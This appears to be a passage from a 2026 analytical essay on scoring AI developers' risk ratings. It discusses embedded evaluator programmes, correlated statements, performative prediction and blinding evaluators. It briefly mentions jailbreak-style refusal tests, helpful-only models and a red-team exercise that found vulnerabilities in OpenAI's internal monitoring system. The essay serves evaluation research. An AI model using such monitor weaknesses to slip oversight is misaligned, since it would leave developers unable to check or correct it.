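| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks, at least one of them internal-only | No results on internal-only models, and possible redactions |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can choose what to look for within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

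OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

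Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and argues that an investigation is not independent when the company being investigated has this much say over it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but considers the programme a retreat from the September pledge.

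Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a separate concern. Transluce is accepting computing power and equipment from OpenAI but no other payment. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

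For scoring, control over publication matters more than most of these terms, because it can invalidate the Begg–Greenes correction. Suppose testers check all 20 lower-rated models in the earlier example and find the ability in four. The developer lets them publish all 16 negative results but only two of the four positive ones. Readers see two positives in 18 tests, so the corrected calculation shows the developer catching 78 per cent of its dangerous models instead of 67. Dividing the models into groups would not fix this, because whether a result is published depends on the result itself.

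There is no evidence that either company has used its powers this way, and Apollo's terms forbid such redactions. Some terms also help a scorer see what is missing. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It will give its complete findings, including those on internal-only models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public record should still list those models as unchecked.

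### How many separate cases there are

Ratings from one developer tend to share the same blind spots, so they are not independent. A common formula estimates how much independent information such a record contains:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of statements, m the number from each developer, and ρ the correlation between the results of two statements by the same developer. A correlation of 0 means that one statement's being right tells nothing about the next, and a correlation of 1 means that a developer's statements are all right or all wrong together. With 24 statements from three developers, eight each, and a correlation of 0.5:

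24/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 24/4.5 ≈ 5.3

The record contains about as much information as five unrelated statements.

| Correlation | Effective number, 24 statements from three developers | Effective number, 240 statements from three developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

Collecting ten times as many statements from the same companies barely helps if the correlation is 0.5. Adding a fourth developer with only eight statements helps more, raising the effective number to 7.1. So if developers forecast their own test scores, as suggested earlier, the forecasts would soon show whether one company was well calibrated on its own tests, but not whether AI developers in general are.

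Nobody appears to have estimated the correlation for real risk statements, and with only three developers the estimate would be very rough. Developers may not count as separate groups either, because some of their tests overlap. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists SecureBio tests among the biology evaluations of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and three of these companies also used questions from LAB-Bench. A fault in shared questions could mislead several companies at once.

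The formula applies to averages, such as the share of all statements that proved right. Comparing tiers loses less information. If a developer overrates all its models by about the same amount, that error cancels out when a scorer compares the developer's High models with those rated below High.

An alternative is to resample whole developers. A computer draws three developers at random from the three in the record, allowing repeats, and includes every statement by each one. It calculates the result, then repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on which developers are in the record.

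Suppose the three developers each made eight statements and were right in 7, 6 and 3 of them, or 16 of 24 in total (67 per cent).

| Method | 95% interval for the share that proves right |
|---|---|
| Treat all 24 statements as independent | 45–84% |
| Resample developers | 38–88% |
| Calculate a t-interval from the three developers' rates | 2% to above 100% |

Resampling gives a wider interval than treating the statements as independent, but it is still much too narrow. Its ends are the rates of the worst and best developers. Three draws from three developers can produce only ten combinations, and none can include a company worse than the worst in the record. The t-interval allows for how little we can learn about other developers from three rates. However, it assumes that the rates follow a bell curve, which is why it extends past 100 per cent. With so few companies, a study should publish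 each developer's results separately and claim little about developers as a group.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A risk rating can change the danger it describes if the developer acts on it. OpenAI responded to its own warning about Astra with delays, stronger safeguards and restricted access. In September, it reported that in its tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model with a lower risk rating. Astra therefore complied with about a fifth as many requests as Sol. Even if each answer from Astra were four times as useful to an attacker, the average harmful request to Astra would produce less harm than one to Sol.

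Doctors have met this problem with models that predict patients' outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a system from the 1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia and associated asthma with lower risk. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their deaths. A hospital that trusted the model and sent these patients home would have put them in danger. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes a related problem. When a model helps doctors save the patients it flags, its predictions begin to look wrong because those patients survive.

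The same can happen with AI incidents. In the next example, a developer warns about 20 of its 40 models and protects only those 20, with safeguards that prevent nine in ten incidents.

| | Models with a warning | Models without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 20 | 20 |
| Serious incidents if nobody added safeguards | 10 | 2 |
| Serious incidents that happen | 1 | 2 |

Someone who counted incidents would conclude that the developer had warned about the wrong models, but tests of the unprotected models would show that the ones it had warned about were five times as dangerous as the others.

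Machine-learning researchers study this effect as performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A forecast is performative if making it changes the outcome. The simplest way to see the consequences is to follow a forecaster who keeps correcting a figure. Say the risk from a model is 40 per cent without safeguards, and each percentage point of stated risk leads the company to add safeguards that lower the real risk by half a point:

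actual risk = 40 − 0.5 × stated risk

If the forecaster states a risk of 40 per cent, the company's safeguards lower it to 20. If the forecaster then states 20 per cent, the company does less and the risk is 30. Stating 30 produces 25, and with further revisions the forecast settles at about 26.7 per cent, where it matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain technical conditions, repeated correction leads to a stable forecast as long as outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. If the safeguards lowered the risk by a full point for each point stated, instead of half a point, the forecast would keep alternating between 40 per cent and zero.

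The stable forecast of 26.7 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but whether the safeguards are necessary depends instead on the 40 per cent risk without them, which would never appear in the incident record. A developer should therefore state both the risk if it does nothing more and the risk with its planned safeguards.

A warning can also help cause the result it predicts. If doctors withdraw intensive treatment because of a poor prognosis and the patient dies, the death seems to confirm the prognosis. Similarly, thieves might use a Critical rating to decide which model to steal.

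### What tests without safeguards can fix

Testing a model with its safeguards off avoids much of the problem, because a filter does not change what the underlying model can do. For example, OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra came from the looser settings meant for defensive security work, not the default product, so stronger safeguards would not have explained a failure on those tests.

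Incident counts have no such protection, because they depend on how many people use a model, who those people are, and where safeguards are missing. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack reflected where OpenAI had applied its safeguards as much as how dangerous the agents were. Counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones would help show how often people try to misuse a model, but it would not measure the model's abilities.

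Testing without safeguards only partly solves the problem, because a developer can also respond to a warning by changing the model itself. Astra was trained to refuse harmful requests, and testers can't switch that training off as they could a filter. They need a version that never learned to refuse, like the "helpful-only" versions Anthropic uses in its biology tests.

A warning can also delay the model that would have confirmed it. OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it tightened security, and restarted the main one on 28 August 2026. A forecast that the next version would reach a given level by the autumn could have failed because of that pause alone. A scorer should treat such a forecast as censored at the start of the pause, not as a false alarm.

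Repairs cause a similar problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This is reasonable, since publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. But if a later tester examines only the repaired model, the assessor's correct warning will look mistaken. The record should therefore also note which version of the model each result describes and which safeguards were in place.

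### Evaluators who have seen the rating

Agreement between a developer and an evaluator is weaker evidence if the evaluator already knew the developer's conclusion. METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from drafts in which Anthropic had already argued that the risk was "very low". It had Anthropic's full report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For its May 2026 review of automated research, it had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had to read Anthropic's arguments to criticise them, but these reviews don't show what rating METR would have given without first seeing Anthropic's.

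Seeing a developer's rating can noticeably raise evaluators' agreement with it, even if the influence is modest. If evaluators working alone would agree with the developer 60 per cent of the time, and seeing the rating leads them to agree in 30 per cent of the other cases, agreement rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72 per cent. The extra 12 points come from the rating's influence and are not evidence about the model.

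Medical trials deal with this by blinding, or keeping information from people whose judgement it might affect. For AI ratings, a third party could have evaluators test several models under code names, without their system cards. The set would include older and lower-rated models, so that being asked to test a model would not reveal its tier. Evaluators would record their own rating and a range of probabilities, and give the third party a dated copy. They would read the developer's report only after this, and then give a second judgement, like the forecasting panel suggested earlier, to show how much the report had influenced them.

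Blinding also has to keep the rating from affecting how hard evaluators try. An evaluator who knows that a model is rated Critical may give it more attempts and a larger token budget, and so find abilities they would have missed in a model rated lower. Fixing the number of attempts and the token budget in advance prevents this. If the results need human judgment, people who did not run the tests can grade the transcripts.

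To check whether the blinding has worked, the third party can ask evaluators to guess each model's tier before they begin, since the results will give them a good idea of the answer. Someone guessing at random between two tiers would get 10 or more of 12 right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the code names had failed. Code names often fail because a model's style, speed and knowledge of recent events can identify it.

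Some results are less open to influence from what the evaluator has read. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Prior reading may affect where an attacker looks, but it does not affect whether a given attack gets past the monitor.

Blinding conflicts with the new kind of access, in which an embedded evaluator reads internal documents and talks to staff. That evaluator will soon learn what the company thinks of its models, but may be the only outsider able to examine them before release. An evaluation organization with enough people could use two teams. One would work inside the company, choosing the models and checking that nothing is missing, while the other tested them elsewhere under code names. The teams would have to avoid discussing the models until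 the second had recorded its ratings.
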